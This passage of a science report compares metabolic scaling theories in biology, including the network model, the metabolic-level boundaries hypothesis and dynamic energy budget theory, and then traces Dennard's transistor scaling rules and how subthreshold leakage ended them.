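If the transition occurs a fixed number of levels from the heart, the predicted curve bends the other way, because a larger animal then gains only viscous levels. The slope rises toward 1, the value for an entirely viscous network. If the transition instead occurs at a constant fraction of the levels, both groups of vessels gain levels as the animal gets larger. This version fits well enough that Kolokotrones and colleagues thought it worth pursuing.

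They had not derived the constant fraction from the physics of blood flow, and said a more detailed calculation of energy losses would have to show whether it was realistic. The original model had a physical basis for its choice because it tied the transition to a particular vessel radius. If the fraction is constant instead, larger mammals have more viscous levels, and the pulse must die out in wider vessels. Anatomists could look for this without measuring metabolic rates, and finding it would support the constant fraction as a mechanism rather than just a change made to match the data.

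Savage and colleagues distinguish between the network framework, which is the general idea that supply networks shape metabolic scaling, and the particular model with its eight assumptions. The distinction is fair, but it leaves the framework harder to test than the model. The model wrongly predicted a concave line. The framework allows a convex or a concave line, depending on where the transition lies, so neither shape can refute it or lend it much support. A forecaster who had only the framework in 1997 could have predicted that the line would curve away from the 3/4 law, but not in which direction.

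The mismatch remained in 2026, when Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues derived the same two-term formula in *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* and reported that it curves the opposite way from the measurements.

Clarke doubts that any change to the network can explain the curvature. Birds, reptiles and fish also have hearts and branching vessels, but Clarke finds no evidence of curvature in them. Even in mammals, the bend is clearest below 150 grams, and above that the relation is effectively a straight line. This objection to the repaired models is serious but not conclusive. Clarke's analysis of resting rates covers 83 birds, 155 reptiles and 69 fish, and a bend that adds 0.3 percentage points of explained variation among 637 mammals could easily go unnoticed in samples of that size.

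Clarke also compared straight-line slopes with both 0.75 and the corrected 0.81:

| Group | Slope at rest | Slope in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals above 150 g | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Birds | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Reptiles | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Fish | 0.83 | no data |

For resting mammals and reptiles, the tests reject an exponent of 0.81 but not 0.75. For fish, they reject 0.75 but not 0.81, and for birds they reject both. The corrected theory does best for mammals in daily life, where the exponent is 0.82 and which its creators considered the most relevant condition. But small mammals have unexpectedly high metabolic rates in daily life too, so the curve still bends in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts.

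### The two ends of the mammalian range

If the slope keeps rising with mass, it must eventually reach 1. Beyond that point, metabolic rate rises faster than mass, so a larger animal no longer uses less energy per kilogram. Kolokotrones and colleagues put this point at around 100 tonnes, which they noted is about the size of the blue whale, the largest animal known. They suggested that metabolic scaling might limit how large an animal can become.

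The match is less impressive than it sounds. Their published coefficients give about 74 tonnes with the temperature correction and 14 tonnes without it, and many whales weigh more than 14 tonnes. The top slope of 0.87 corresponds to a mammal of about half a tonne on the fitted curve, so the extrapolation covers a further factor of 200 in mass. They acknowledged that the unlimited rise might reflect the shortage of data on large animals. The defence against MacKay, that the quadratic serves only to detect curvature, also weakens the extrapolation, because such a quadratic is no guide to what happens far outside the data. The network models do not support the extrapolation either, because their slopes all settle at a constant value in very large animals and so set no upper limit on size without a further assumption.

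The theory did better at the lower limit of mammal size. West and his collaborators calculated the mass below which even a mammal's major arteries would be too narrow to carry a pulse. This minimum was about 1 gram, close to the mass of the smallest shrews. Below it, metabolic rate should fall in direct proportion to mass, down to a single cell. West and Brown report that this gives the correct rate for mammalian cells grown in a dish, without a blood supply. But the minimum mass depends on the estimate of 24 viscous levels that Savage and colleagues questioned. They thought it unlikely that a shrew's pulse disappears as soon as blood leaves the aorta.

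### The dispute over small plants

The theory has a separate model for plants, and its creators could claim that a deviation in plants matched their prediction. In *Study challenges metabolic scaling law*, Phillips (2006) reported that Peter Reich of the University of Minnesota and colleagues had measured about 500 seedlings and saplings from 43 species. They found that respiration rose in direct proportion to mass, with an exponent of 1. Plants grown indoors and outdoors respired at different rates for the same mass, but the exponent was the same in both groups. Reich argued that nitrogen, not the plant's vessels, limits respiration, partly because leaves can exchange gases by diffusion.

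Brian Enquist replied that the network theory predicts this result. A large plant must thicken its branches as they lengthen, or it will topple under its own weight, and the 3/4 exponent depends on that relation between thickness and length. Seedlings do not face this constraint, so according to Enquist the exponent should be 1 in very small plants and decline to 3/4 in small trees and larger plants. The resulting curve is concave, like the one the formula gives for mammals.

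Enquist's defence is stronger than the one for small mammals, because the departure is in the direction the original model predicted and the observed slope of 1 agrees with it. But Karl Niklas of Cornell University, who also thought a metabolic theory could explain the finding, told Phillips that biologists had known for some time that small plants probably scale this way. Reich's explanation accounts for the slope of 1 equally well. Large trees, for which Enquist expected an exponent of 3/4, would have been a better test, but Reich's sample contained none. Enquist also did not say at what mass the bend should begin, so a slope of 1 in almost any sample of young plants would agree with the theory.

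## Competing explanations of metabolic scaling and the data that separated them

A 3/4 exponent is not enough to show which explanation is correct, because several theories derive it from premises that have little in common. The slope of 1 in seedlings is not enough either.

### Several routes to 3/4

In 1973 Thomas McMahon derived the 3/4 exponent from mechanical stability. To avoid buckling under its own weight as it grows, a column can lengthen only as the 2/3 power of its radius. Its mass then grows as the 8/3 power of its radius, and its cross-section as the 3/4 power of its mass. McMahon assumed that a muscle's power is proportional to its cross-section and that metabolic rate is proportional to muscle power. Ilker and colleagues explain that the argument lost favour because muscle power matters little in an animal at rest, and many organisms have no muscles.

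In 1999 Banavar, Maritan and Rinaldo derived the 3/4 exponent from a supply network without assuming anything about pulses or the branching of arteries. Suppose the sites that consume blood are evenly spaced around the heart, and the farthest is k links away. The number of sites grows as k³, and so does metabolic rate. The blood for a typical site passes through a number of links proportional to k, so the blood in transit grows as k⁴. If blood is a fixed share of body mass, metabolic rate grows as mass to the 3/4. Ilker and colleagues found that this derivation implicitly requires the speed of blood in each link to be exactly proportional to the link's length.

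A measured exponent of 0.75 therefore supports all of these theories equally, but some of them differ in their other predictions. Clarke concludes that the choice between them depends on their physical realism and internal consistency, since they all describe the same pattern. This is true of the exponent but too pessimistic in general.

| Theory | What governs metabolic rate | Exponent across species |
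|---|---|---|
| Network theory of 1997 | Blood supply | Falls from 1 toward 3/4 with size |
| Banavar, Maritan and Rinaldo | Blood supply | 3/4 in large networks |
| McMahon | Cross-section of muscle | 3/4 |
| Dynamic energy budget theory | Upkeep of tissue, fueled by reserves | Falls from 1 toward 3/4 with size |
| Two-term model | Work in the tissues plus heat lost through the skin | Rises from 2/3 toward 1 with size |
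| Metabolic-level boundaries hypothesis | Upkeep of tissue and exchange through surfaces | Between 2/3 and 1, depending on activity and temperature |

The two-term model is the only theory with a size-dependent exponent whose curve bends the same way as the mammal data. Ballesteros and colleagues published this version in 2018, eight years after the curvature analysis, so it did not predict the curvature in advance. Ilker and colleagues also object that the model treats metabolic rate as an input of energy that an animal divides between work and waste heat, whereas physiologists measure the heat an animal gives off.

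Body shape provides another test of the network theory, which predicts an exponent of about 2/3 for flat organisms. Its creators suggested flatworms and sheet-like colonies of bryozoans (tiny aquatic animals) as examples. Clarke reports exponents of 0.72 and 0.75 for two flatworms and 0.99 to 1.19 for the sheet-like colonies. The flatworms are a weak test because they have some thickness, but the bryozoans are far from the prediction. *Effects of Contingency versus Constraints on the Body-Mass Scaling of Metabolic Rate* (Glazier, 2018) reports that open-water invertebrates that grow mainly in two dimensions also have exponents close to 1. This is expected if exchange through the body surface governs metabolism, whereas the network models predict between 1/2 and 2/3.

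### The metabolic-level boundaries hypothesis

Douglas Glazier, a biologist at Juniata College, argues that there is no single exponent to explain. In his metabolic-level boundaries hypothesis, two processes set the limits between which the exponent varies. Tissue needs upkeep in proportion to its volume, which alone would give an exponent of 1. Oxygen, food, waste and heat must pass through surfaces, and that constraint alone would give the surface law's 2/3.

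The balance between upkeep and exchange through surfaces depends on the metabolic level, which is an organism's metabolic rate for its size. The exponent approaches 1 when the level is low and upkeep dominates, and 2/3 when the level is high in a resting animal and surface exchange dominates. During hard exercise, the muscles use most of the energy, and because their power depends on their volume, the exponent rises toward 1 again.

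Hibernation supports this account. When mammals become torpid, their metabolic scaling exponent changes from about 0.67–0.75 to about 1, although their arteries keep the same layout. The network theory could be defended on the grounds that arteries set an animal's maximum capacity, which a torpid animal does not use, but then the 3/4 exponent should appear at full exertion, where the measured value is about 0.87.

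Cell size provides a weaker test. Larger cells have less surface area relative to their volume, which should lower the metabolic level and raise the exponent. *How Metabolic Rate Relates to Cell Size* reports a correlation of 0.52 between cell size and exponent in 22 species of fish, so cell size accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the exponent.

### The temperature test

Temperature is a sharper test, because the hypothesis predicts opposite results for cold-blooded and warm-blooded animals. Warmth speeds up metabolism in cold-blooded animals, so their slope should fall. Birds and mammals burn extra energy to keep warm in the cold, so warmth lowers their metabolic level and their slope should rise. The metabolic theory of ecology, which adds a temperature term to the network theory, predicts that the coefficient will change but the slope will not in either group, because it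 assumes that warming multiplies the metabolic rates of large and small animals by the same factor.

Glazier compared these predictions with four published data sets:

- **Crustaceans:** oxygen use at the temperatures of their native habitats, from Ivleva (1980).
- **Bony fishes:** slopes within species, also at native temperatures, from Killen and colleagues (2010).
- **Birds:** the food energy that caged birds needed to keep a steady weight, from Kendeigh and colleagues (1977).
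- **Mammals:** oxygen use of fasting arctic species weighing up to 14 kilograms, from Withers and colleagues (1979).

Slopes decreased with temperature in the crustaceans and fishes and increased with it in the birds and mammals, as the hypothesis predicts. Three of the data sets are decades older than the hypothesis, so this result shows that the hypothesis fits existing data, not that it forecast them.

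The birds and mammals also fell well below the hypothesis's lower limit of 2/3. At 0 °C their slopes were 0.52 for perching birds, 0.53 for other birds and 0.40 for mammals. Glazier amended the hypothesis to include insulation. Heat loss grows with surface area, as the 0.67 power of mass, but larger mammals are better insulated, and insulation grows as about the 0.17 power of mass. Dividing the first by the second gives an exponent of 0.50, close to the 0.45 to 0.55 that physiologists had measured separately for heat loss in birds and mammals.

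The amendment has independent support and leads to a new prediction. In mammals above about 10 kilograms, insulation stops improving with size, so their slope in the cold should return to about 0.67. Glazier had no data on mammals that large to test this.

However, the results for warm-blooded animals don't strongly support the rest of the hypothesis. Because these animals keep a constant temperature, their metabolic slope in the cold must match the slope of heat loss, whatever governs metabolism in comfortable conditions. Cold-blooded animals are a better test of the two limits, but the evidence from them conflicts. In marine zooplankton, the exponent falls from 0.830 in cold northern waters to 0.691 in temperate waters and 0.538 in tropical ones. It falls with warmth, as the hypothesis predicts, but the tropical value is below 2/3, which insulation cannot explain.

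Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Intraspecific Versus Interspecific Scaling of Metabolic Rate*, found no such effect in a much larger sample of 3,767 measurements from 174 species of cold-blooded animals. The effect of body mass did not change significantly with temperature either within species (p = 0.37) or across them (p = 0.88), and a model without an interaction between mass and temperature fitted better. This counts against a general temperature effect on the slope, although an average over many species can hide opposite responses. Glazier expects the slope to fall consistently with warming mainly in organisms that stay in one place, such as mussels, because warmth also changes how much mobile animals move. But most of the crustaceans and fishes in Glazier's own test are also mobile.

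### Dynamic energy budgets and growth

Dynamic energy budget theory, developed by Kooijman and others, starts from how an organism stores and spends energy. It divides body mass into structure, which needs upkeep, and reserves such as fat, which supply the energy. As Ilker and colleagues present it, the comparison between species has three steps:

1. Resting metabolic rate pays for the upkeep of structure, so it is proportional to structural mass, S.
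2. Reserves form pools, such as fat droplets, and energy leaves them through their surfaces. If the mass of each pool grows in proportion to S, the surface per gram of reserve shrinks as S^(−1/3). Metabolic rate is therefore also proportional to R·S^(−1/3), where R is the total mass of reserves.
3. Both expressions must give the same metabolic rate, so reserves grow as S^(4/3).

Total mass is S + R, so M = a·B + b·B^(4/3), where B is metabolic rate and a and b are constants. The network theory's equation has the same form, and both curve in the wrong direction for mammals, so even the curvature cannot distinguish the two theories.

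The two theories do differ about growth. In 2001 West, Brown and Enquist applied the 3/4 exponent to a single animal as it matures:

B₀·M^(3/4) = Bₘ·M + Eₘ·(dM/dt)

The left side of the equation is the animal's metabolic rate. On the right, Bₘ is the power needed to maintain a gram of tissue, Eₘ is the energy needed to make a gram of tissue, and dM/dt is the rate of growth. The power needed for maintenance rises faster with mass than metabolic rate does, so growth slows and stops at an adult size. After rescaling, the growth curves of 13 kinds of animals, including cows and guppies, fell on a single line.

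Ilker and colleagues repeated the rescaling with exponents of 0.55 and 0.95, and the curves still fell on one line. The curves for quail and turkeys did too, although their exponents start above 1 and drop below it as the birds grow. The shared line, which had seemed to support the network theory, therefore shows only that metabolic rate generally rises more slowly than mass.

Clarke also found an error in the original growth model's energy accounting. Metabolic rate measures energy that leaves the body as heat, so the same energy cannot also be stored in new tissue. More than 99 percent of the energy in a typical protein comes from the building blocks in food, and less than 1 percent comes from metabolism. Later versions changed the accounting, but Clarke judges that dynamic energy budget theory and older energy-balance equations still describe individual growth better.

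Dynamic energy budget theory, unlike the network growth model, predicts that reserves make up a larger share of the body in larger species but a constant share as one animal grows. The closest test uses the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea*, which grows when fed and shrinks when starved. Thommen and colleagues found in 2019 that its metabolic rate follows the 3/4 law almost perfectly, and that its reserves scale as about the 1.6 power of its structure. The theory predicts a power of 1 within a species and only 4/3 between species. The measured power clearly disagrees with both predictions, but feeding and starvation change reserves directly, so growth at a steady food supply would be a fairer test.

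The flatworm has a 3/4 exponent but no circulatory system, so it is a greater problem for anyone who treats that exponent as a sign of a supply network. Its cells use energy at nearly the same rate in small and large worms, but cells in the largest worms contain 88 times as much of the main storage fat as cells in the smallest. The stored fat and sugar add mass but little metabolism, which produces the exponent.

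### Can variation refute a coarse law?

Supporters of a universal theory intend the 3/4 law to describe the central tendency over a wide range of sizes, and don't claim that every species lies on the line. They attribute deviations to ecology, evolution or measurement error, and say that biologists who concentrate on the deviations miss the overall pattern.

Clarke gives a physiological version of this defence. An individual can change its blood flow by a factor of about ten, which covers its changing needs from hour to hour. Under the 3/4 law, though, a mammal a million times as heavy as another needs about 30,000 times as much energy. Clarke infers that the structure of the circulation determines scaling over the full range of sizes, even though demand determines an individual's metabolic rate at any moment. But this comparison shows only that large animals need large supply networks, and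 natural selection could also have fitted the network to a demand that scales for other reasons.

Wang and Zhao's averages fit the coarse law well, with a mean exponent of 0.760 within species and 0.768 across them. Group means ranged from 0.722 in annelid worms to 0.816 in fishes, and Wang and Zhao attribute the overall value to averaging over different kinds of animals.

The defence is sound in principle, but the network theory provides no separate way to calculate most of its exceptions. A feather's slow fall does not refute the law of falling bodies, because physicists can calculate the air resistance separately.

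In *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, Glazier (2022) argues that the search for one law and one mechanism kept biologists from recognizing variation in the exponent. Glazier counted 358 studies between 1900 and 2019 that documented significant variation, against 22 that supported a single value of 3/4. Reports of variation became less frequent in the 1990s and early 2000s, when the 3/4 law was most influential, and then rose from 34 in the 1990s to 82 in the 2010s. Glazier calls this circumstantial evidence for the argument. The totals also cannot refute a central tendency, since a study can find variation around an average of 3/4.

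A better argument is that if measurement error caused most of the variation, exponents should converge on 0.75 as the range of body masses widens. Glazier surveyed 642 scaling relationships from 218 animal species and found that 50 percent had exponents significantly different from 0.75. Among those covering at least two and a half orders of magnitude in mass, 88 percent did. Wider ranges make even small differences statistically significant, so the percentages alone exaggerate the departure from 0.75. But the exponents in the widest data sets were also spread between about 0.5 and 1 rather than clustered around 0.75.

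Glazier suggests that average exponents near 3/4 may reflect variation between two limits, 2/3 and 1. This explanation is incomplete, because values spread evenly between those limits would average 0.83. The average also depends on which organisms a survey includes. Glazier cites mean exponents of 0.67 for gastropods, 0.83 for insects and 0.95 for open-water invertebrates.

### Where the debate stands

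Few specialists still defend one power law for all life. Ilker and colleagues call it "too reductive", but they consider power laws useful approximations within particular groups. Across the 22 orders of magnitude in mass from bacteria to whales, metabolic rate is roughly proportional to mass. Of the organisms Ilker and colleagues plotted, 86 percent have a metabolic rate per gram within a factor of ten of the average. Within groups, body mass explains 84 percent of the variation in the rate per gram among birds and 79 percent among mammals, but only 42 percent among cold-blooded animals and 3 percent among bacteria and other prokaryotes.

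A single power law also doesn't hold within every species. One fits the flatworm, but tobacco hornworm caterpillars seem to have a different exponent at each of five stages between molts. Biologists still disagree about whether these are separate power laws or a single one with an exponent of about 0.9.

There is less agreement about the cause. Clarke considers the network theory the most widely accepted physical explanation for organisms with a circulatory system, but acknowledges there is no consensus on whether it is internally consistent. The pattern among invertebrates gives it some support. Sponges, jellyfish and comb jellies, which have no circulatory system, have exponents of 0.92 to 0.97, while most groups that have one have exponents between 0.6 and 0.8. But under the theory the exponent should be at least 0.75, and it is 0.69 for crabs and their relatives and 0.61 for bristle worms.

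Other reviewers have stopped looking for a single cause. *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* calls the search for a universal mechanism "futile". *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* argues that different causes may operate in different settings. For example, the difficulty of absorbing food through a larger gut might affect adults of different species but not an embryo living on yolk.

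### Which evidence changed opinion

Variation in metabolic scaling within species did little to change theorists' minds for most of a century. By Glazier's count, reports of it rose from the 1910s to a peak of 56 in the 1970s, but theorists could attribute it to the narrow range of body sizes within most species. Differences between groups of species were harder to dismiss. Reports of those peaked at 44 in the 2010s, after several critical reviews, and Glazier judges that many more researchers now reject a universal 3/4 law than accept it. Glazier is a leading critic of the law, but Clarke, who is more sympathetic to the network theory, also reports a range of exponents.

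The same evidence has done less to displace the network theory as a mechanism. Clarke takes the curve in mammals as a sign that another factor, possibly heat loss, affects small mammals. That may be right, since the model does worst on mammals and birds, the two warm-blooded groups. But no theory of heat loss yet explains both the curve in mammals and the shallow slope in birds.

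## Dennard's transistor scaling and the exception written into it

Transistor scaling began with a mechanism, unlike metabolic scaling, where biologists measured the rates first and still disagree about the mechanism behind them. In the early 1970s, a group at IBM used equations that engineers already trusted to derive a scaling method for designing smaller transistors. The group also found from these equations that one part of a transistor's behaviour would not shrink with the rest.

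### How a field-effect transistor works

A field-effect transistor is a switch made of silicon. Current can flow between two contacts, the source and the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. A third electrode, the gate, lies above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. When the gate voltage exceeds a value called the threshold voltage, it draws enough electrons into the channel to turn the switch on. Below the threshold, the switch is off, or nearly so. Manufacturers dope the silicon by adding small amounts of other elements that change how it conducts. In a computer chip, a transistor that turns on charges or discharges the wires and gates connected to it, which takes time and energy and produces heat.

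### From a memory project to a design method

Critchlow recounts in *MOSFET Scaling* (1999) that IBM wanted a memory chip costing about a thousandth as much per bit as the main memory of 1970. Robert Dennard, who worked in Critchlow's department, had invented a single-transistor memory cell. In *Past Progress and Future Challenges in LSI Technology* (2015), Dennard describes the task as making this kind of memory 25 times denser, which meant reducing the smallest dimensions on the chip from 5 micrometres to 1.

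Transistors of that size did not work properly. Dennard (1981) recalled that the threshold voltage dropped sharply once the source and drain were less than about 4 micrometres apart. The source and drain each have a depletion region around them, a zone with almost no mobile charge, and when the two regions begin to merge, the gate loses control of the channel. The width of a depletion region is proportional to the square root of the voltage divided by the doping. If engineers divide the voltage by k and multiply the doping by k, that ratio falls by a factor of k² and the width falls by a factor of k. If they also divide every other dimension by k, the smaller transistor has the same pattern of electric fields as the larger one.

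The field strength also stays the same, because it equals voltage divided by distance. Critchlow and Dennard therefore expected the small transistor to be as reliable as the large one. They decided to shrink a transistor they knew well instead of designing a new one. A few days later, Dennard and a colleague, Fritz Gaensslen, had derived the scaling rules and their limitations.

### The rules of 1974

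Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues published the full rules in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). Engineers set the quantities in the first three rows of this table, and these determine the rest.

| Quantity | Multiplied by | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and insulator thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Doping | k | 1.4 |
| Current | 1/k | 0.71 |
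| Capacitance (charge needed per volt) | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Delay of a circuit | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power of a circuit | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

Current falls by a factor of k because the channel is k times narrower and the current per micrometre of width stays the same. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k. Voltage also falls by k, so the charge a circuit has to move, which is capacitance times voltage, falls by k². A current only k times smaller moves that charge in 1/k of the time. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by k². The circuit's area falls by the same factor, so power per unit of area does not change.

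A typical generation of chips had k = 1.4, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Suppose a chip has 100 million transistors, runs at 1 gigahertz and uses 50 watts. Its successor has 196 million transistors on the same area, runs at 1.4 gigahertz and still uses 50 watts. Each switching event takes 36 percent as much energy, which offsets having almost twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often.

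Each row is a power law in the size of the transistor. The exponent is 1 for delay, 2 for power per circuit and 0 for power per area. Dennard and colleagues checked the rules for k = 5 by building transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick. When they divided the larger transistor's voltages and currents by five, its curves closely matched those of the smaller one, whose threshold voltage was also five times lower. They attributed the exact match in current to luck, because they were unsure of the channel lengths used in the comparison. More accurate measurements on larger transistors showed that heavier doping made the electrons about 10 percent less mobile.

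Unlike Kleiber's law, which describes animals that nobody designed, the transistor rules are conditional. They predict how speed and power will change if engineers shrink the dimensions and voltages together. A chip with a higher power density than predicted doesn't necessarily contradict the rules, because its designers may have kept the voltage high. For this report, the theory breaks when engineers can no longer gain by following it.

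### The part that does not scale

The rules require the threshold voltage to fall along with the other voltages, but a transistor does not switch off completely at its threshold. The gate controls an energy barrier between source and drain. Because electrons in warm silicon have a spread of energies, a few always have enough to cross the barrier. This current through a switched-off transistor is called subthreshold leakage.

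The spread of energies depends on temperature. In volts it is kT/q, where k here is Boltzmann's constant and not the scaling factor, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature this is about 26 millivolts. Leakage falls exponentially as the threshold rises:

leakage ∝ 10^(−Vt/S), with S = 2.3 · n · kT/q

Vt is the threshold voltage, S is the increase in threshold that cuts leakage to a tenth, and n measures how well the gate controls the barrier. Perfect control means n = 1, so S cannot be less than about 60 millivolts at room temperature. The National Research Council gives 1.3 as a typical value of n. S is then about 77 millivolts at room temperature and 96 millivolts in a chip at 100 °C, close to the round figure of 100 millivolts that engineers often use.

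Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts. If leakage rises tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold drops, halving it to 400 raises leakage 10,000-fold, and halving it again to 200 raises leakage another 100-fold. With the National Research Council's value for the current at the barrier, a hundred million transistors, each 1 micrometre wide, would leak a total of about a millionth of an ampere at 800 millivolts and about one ampere at 200.

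An engineer who watched only speed and total power would have had little warning. At a threshold of 400 millivolts, the same chip would leak a hundredth of an ampere, too little to visibly change a plot of power in watts. The engineer could have seen the warning in the leakage formula, in which each further cut in the threshold multiplies the current.

Dennard and colleagues also listed problems with the wires between transistors. When a wire's thickness, width and length all shrink by a factor of k, its resistance rises by a factor of k. Signals take as long as before to travel along it, even though the transistors have become faster. The current density in the wire also rises by a factor of k. They suggested widening the wires that carry power.

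### What the 1974 paper says about leakage

Dennard and colleagues raised the problem of leakage directly after reporting that their experiment confirmed the scaling rules. They wrote that the subthreshold region is one area where "the device characteristics fail to scale". They gave the formula for the subthreshold slope and pointed out that the slope is the same for the large and the small transistor.

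Dennard and his colleagues also considered dividing the absolute temperature by the scaling factor k, which would make the leakage curve scale too. For their fivefold shrink, that would have meant cooling the chip from about 300 to 60 kelvin. They objected that electrons move more easily through cold silicon, so the current would no longer follow the scaling rules. They concluded that designers would have to accept the exception for transistors operating at room temperature and above.

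Dennard and his colleagues wrote that the nonscaling slope was "of particular concern to miniature dynamic memory circuits", which store each bit as charge on a capacitor behind a transistor. If the transistor leaks, the charge drains away and the bit is lost. One of their two improved transistors had better control of the threshold but turned off less sharply. They judged it barely suitable for memory, so they preferred the other.

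Dennard and his coauthors did not mention leakage when they discussed power. They calculated a circuit's power as voltage times current, with each falling by a factor of k, and concluded that even with many more circuits on a chip "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

Later engineers have described the paper in ways that seem to conflict. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, credit Dennard with noting the fundamental problem, that not all of a transistor's voltages can scale. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* wrongly says that the original paper ignored leakage. Mark Bohr of Intel made a narrower claim in 2007, that the paper ignored the effect of subthreshold leakage on total chip power. Bohr and Horowitz's group are both right, because the paper identified the cause of the problem but ignored its consequence for chip power.

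The omission was reasonable in 1974. The logic circuits of the time drew current even while holding a value, so a tiny leakage made no difference to their power. In the 1980s the industry changed to CMOS, in which transistors work in complementary pairs and one of each pair is always off when the circuit is idle, so the circuit uses energy almost only when it switches. This cut power consumption by more than a factor of ten, but it also meant that any leakage through the switched-off transistors made an idle circuit use power. Logic can tolerate much more leakage than a memory cell, and Dennard, Solomon and colleagues (2001), in *Device scaling limits of Si MOSFETs and their application dependencies*, treated the limits of scaling as dependent on the application.

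The theory therefore identified a condition that would fail and predicted that leakage would increase as voltages fell, but it did not predict the size at which the failure would occur. Predicting that required an estimate of how much leakage a chip could tolerate, and forecasts of when it would happen came from other work.

### How the industry put off the break

For about 15 years chipmakers did not follow the voltage rule. According to Critchlow, they kept the supply at 5 volts as transistors shrank so that new chips would work with existing ones. When companies discussed 3.3 volts in the mid-1980s, their systems and marketing staff resisted because of the industry's large investment in 5-volt parts. Voltages began to fall only when heat and damage from high electric fields became pressing problems.

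Even then, voltages fell more slowly than the transistors shrank. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues used data on 790 processors to show that voltage fell roughly as the square root of feature size between the 600-nanometre and 130-nanometre generations. The fitted exponent was 0.63, whereas the 1974 rules require 1. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, found the same square-root trend in their own records. They believed it arose because designers wanted steady gains in speed without the rapid growth in leakage that lowering the threshold voltage faster would have caused.

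The 1974 paper gives enough numbers to estimate how much this delayed the break. Its directly scaled transistor was 1 micrometre long and had a threshold of 0.4 volts. Halving it under the strict rules would give a threshold of 0.2 volts at 0.5 micrometres. The improved transistor started from 0.9 volts at the same length, so it would reach 0.2 volts at about 0.22 micrometres. When thresholds actually approached 0.2 volts, gates were 0.05 to 0.07 micrometres long. Departing from the rules let engineers make transistors roughly three to ten times shorter than these calculated lengths before leakage stopped them.

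As a result, chips produced more heat per unit area. Between Intel's 80386 processor of 1985 and the Pentium 4, feature size fell 16-fold but voltage only fourfold. Clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose 200-fold instead of the 16-fold that faster transistors would have allowed, because designers also divided the work into shorter steps. Danowitz and colleagues calculated that these changes should have raised power density 200-fold. More efficient circuit design, such as switching off the clock in idle parts of a chip, held the increase to about 32-fold by 2005. The prediction of constant power density had therefore failed long before voltage scaling stopped, but this does not count against the theory, because voltage fell less and frequency rose more than the theory assumed.

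### Why voltage stopped near 1 volt

Leakage became a significant part of total power in the 90-nanometre generation, when supply voltages were 1 to 1.2 volts. Dennard and colleagues wrote in 2006 that, from that generation on, lowering the supply and threshold voltages together would increase the total power needed for a given speed, because the extra leakage would outweigh the saving in switching energy.

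Designers could have lowered the supply voltage while holding the threshold voltage fixed, but this would have slowed the chip. The current that drives a circuit depends roughly on the difference between the two voltages. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, cutting the supply from 1.0 to 0.7 volts reduces that difference from 0.7 to 0.4 volts. The circuit then has 30 percent less charge to move but 43 percent less current, so its delay rises by about 22 percent. Switching energy, which depends on the square of the supply voltage, falls by about half. Trading speed for energy in this way can be worthwhile, but the 1974 rules had improved both at once.

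Horowitz and colleagues describe the change as a shift from scaling to optimization. For any supply voltage, one threshold voltage gives the lowest total energy at a given speed, and at that threshold leakage uses about 30 percent as much power as switching. High leakage in a fast chip is therefore intentional. For a simple 90-nanometre circuit, they calculated a best threshold of 0.18 volts with a 1-volt supply and 0.32 volts with a 0.55-volt supply. The best threshold thus rose as the supply voltage fell, whereas under the 1974 rules the two fall together.

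Slides from the National Research Council (2011) give a rule of thumb that leads to a similar figure. A good switch needs a threshold of at least 0.2 to 0.3 volts, and the supply should be at least three times the threshold, so the lowest practical supply is between 0.6 and 0.9 volts.

The insulator under the gate reached a limit at about the same time. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) reports significant leakage through insulators less than seven atoms thick, because electrons can tunnel through them. In 1974, Dennard and colleagues had treated thin insulators as difficult to make, which is a separate problem from tunneling. New gate materials later reduced the leakage from tunneling, but they did not change kT/q.

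Cooling a transistor lowers the voltage needed to cut its leakage. In *Very small MOSFET's for low-temperature operation*, Gaensslen, Rideout and colleagues (1977) studied transistors about 1 micrometre long down to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, where an ideal transistor needs only 15 millivolts to cut leakage to a tenth. Two of them had worked on the 1974 paper, where the faster electrons in cold silicon were an objection to cooling because they upset the scaling rules, even though they would make a chip faster. Cooling was physically sound but did not spread because, according to the National Research Council, the power and cost of refrigeration usually far exceed the gains.

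### What happened to speed and transistor counts

Transistors could still shrink after the voltage stopped falling, but each generation made the chip hotter. The table shows one generation with k = 1.4. The middle column follows the rules Dennard and colleagues worked out in 2006 for scaling at constant voltage, and the last column applies the same arithmetic to a chip whose clock speed stays the same.

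| Change in one generation | Rules of 1974 | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Energy per switching event | × 0.36 | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
| Switching events per second | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Chips had little room for this increase, because the practical limit for cooling a processor with air is about 130 watts and the fastest ones were already close to it. Designers therefore stopped raising the clock frequency, even though transistors kept getting faster. Sources date the change differently because they look at different signs of it. Danowitz and colleagues see frequencies stagnating from about 2000 and voltage scaling slowing from the 130-nanometre generation. The National Research Council's slides place the stall in performance growth in 2004, and Shape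 of Code dates the end of rising frequencies and Dennard scaling to 2007.

Transistor counts kept rising as well. Manufacturers introduced a new generation every two to three years up to 130 nanometres, and about every two years from 90 nanometres. In the 25 years after the 80386 came out, the area of a transistor shrank almost 4,000-fold. The number of transistors on a processor rose even more, 16,000-fold, because chips also grew and designers packed transistors more tightly.

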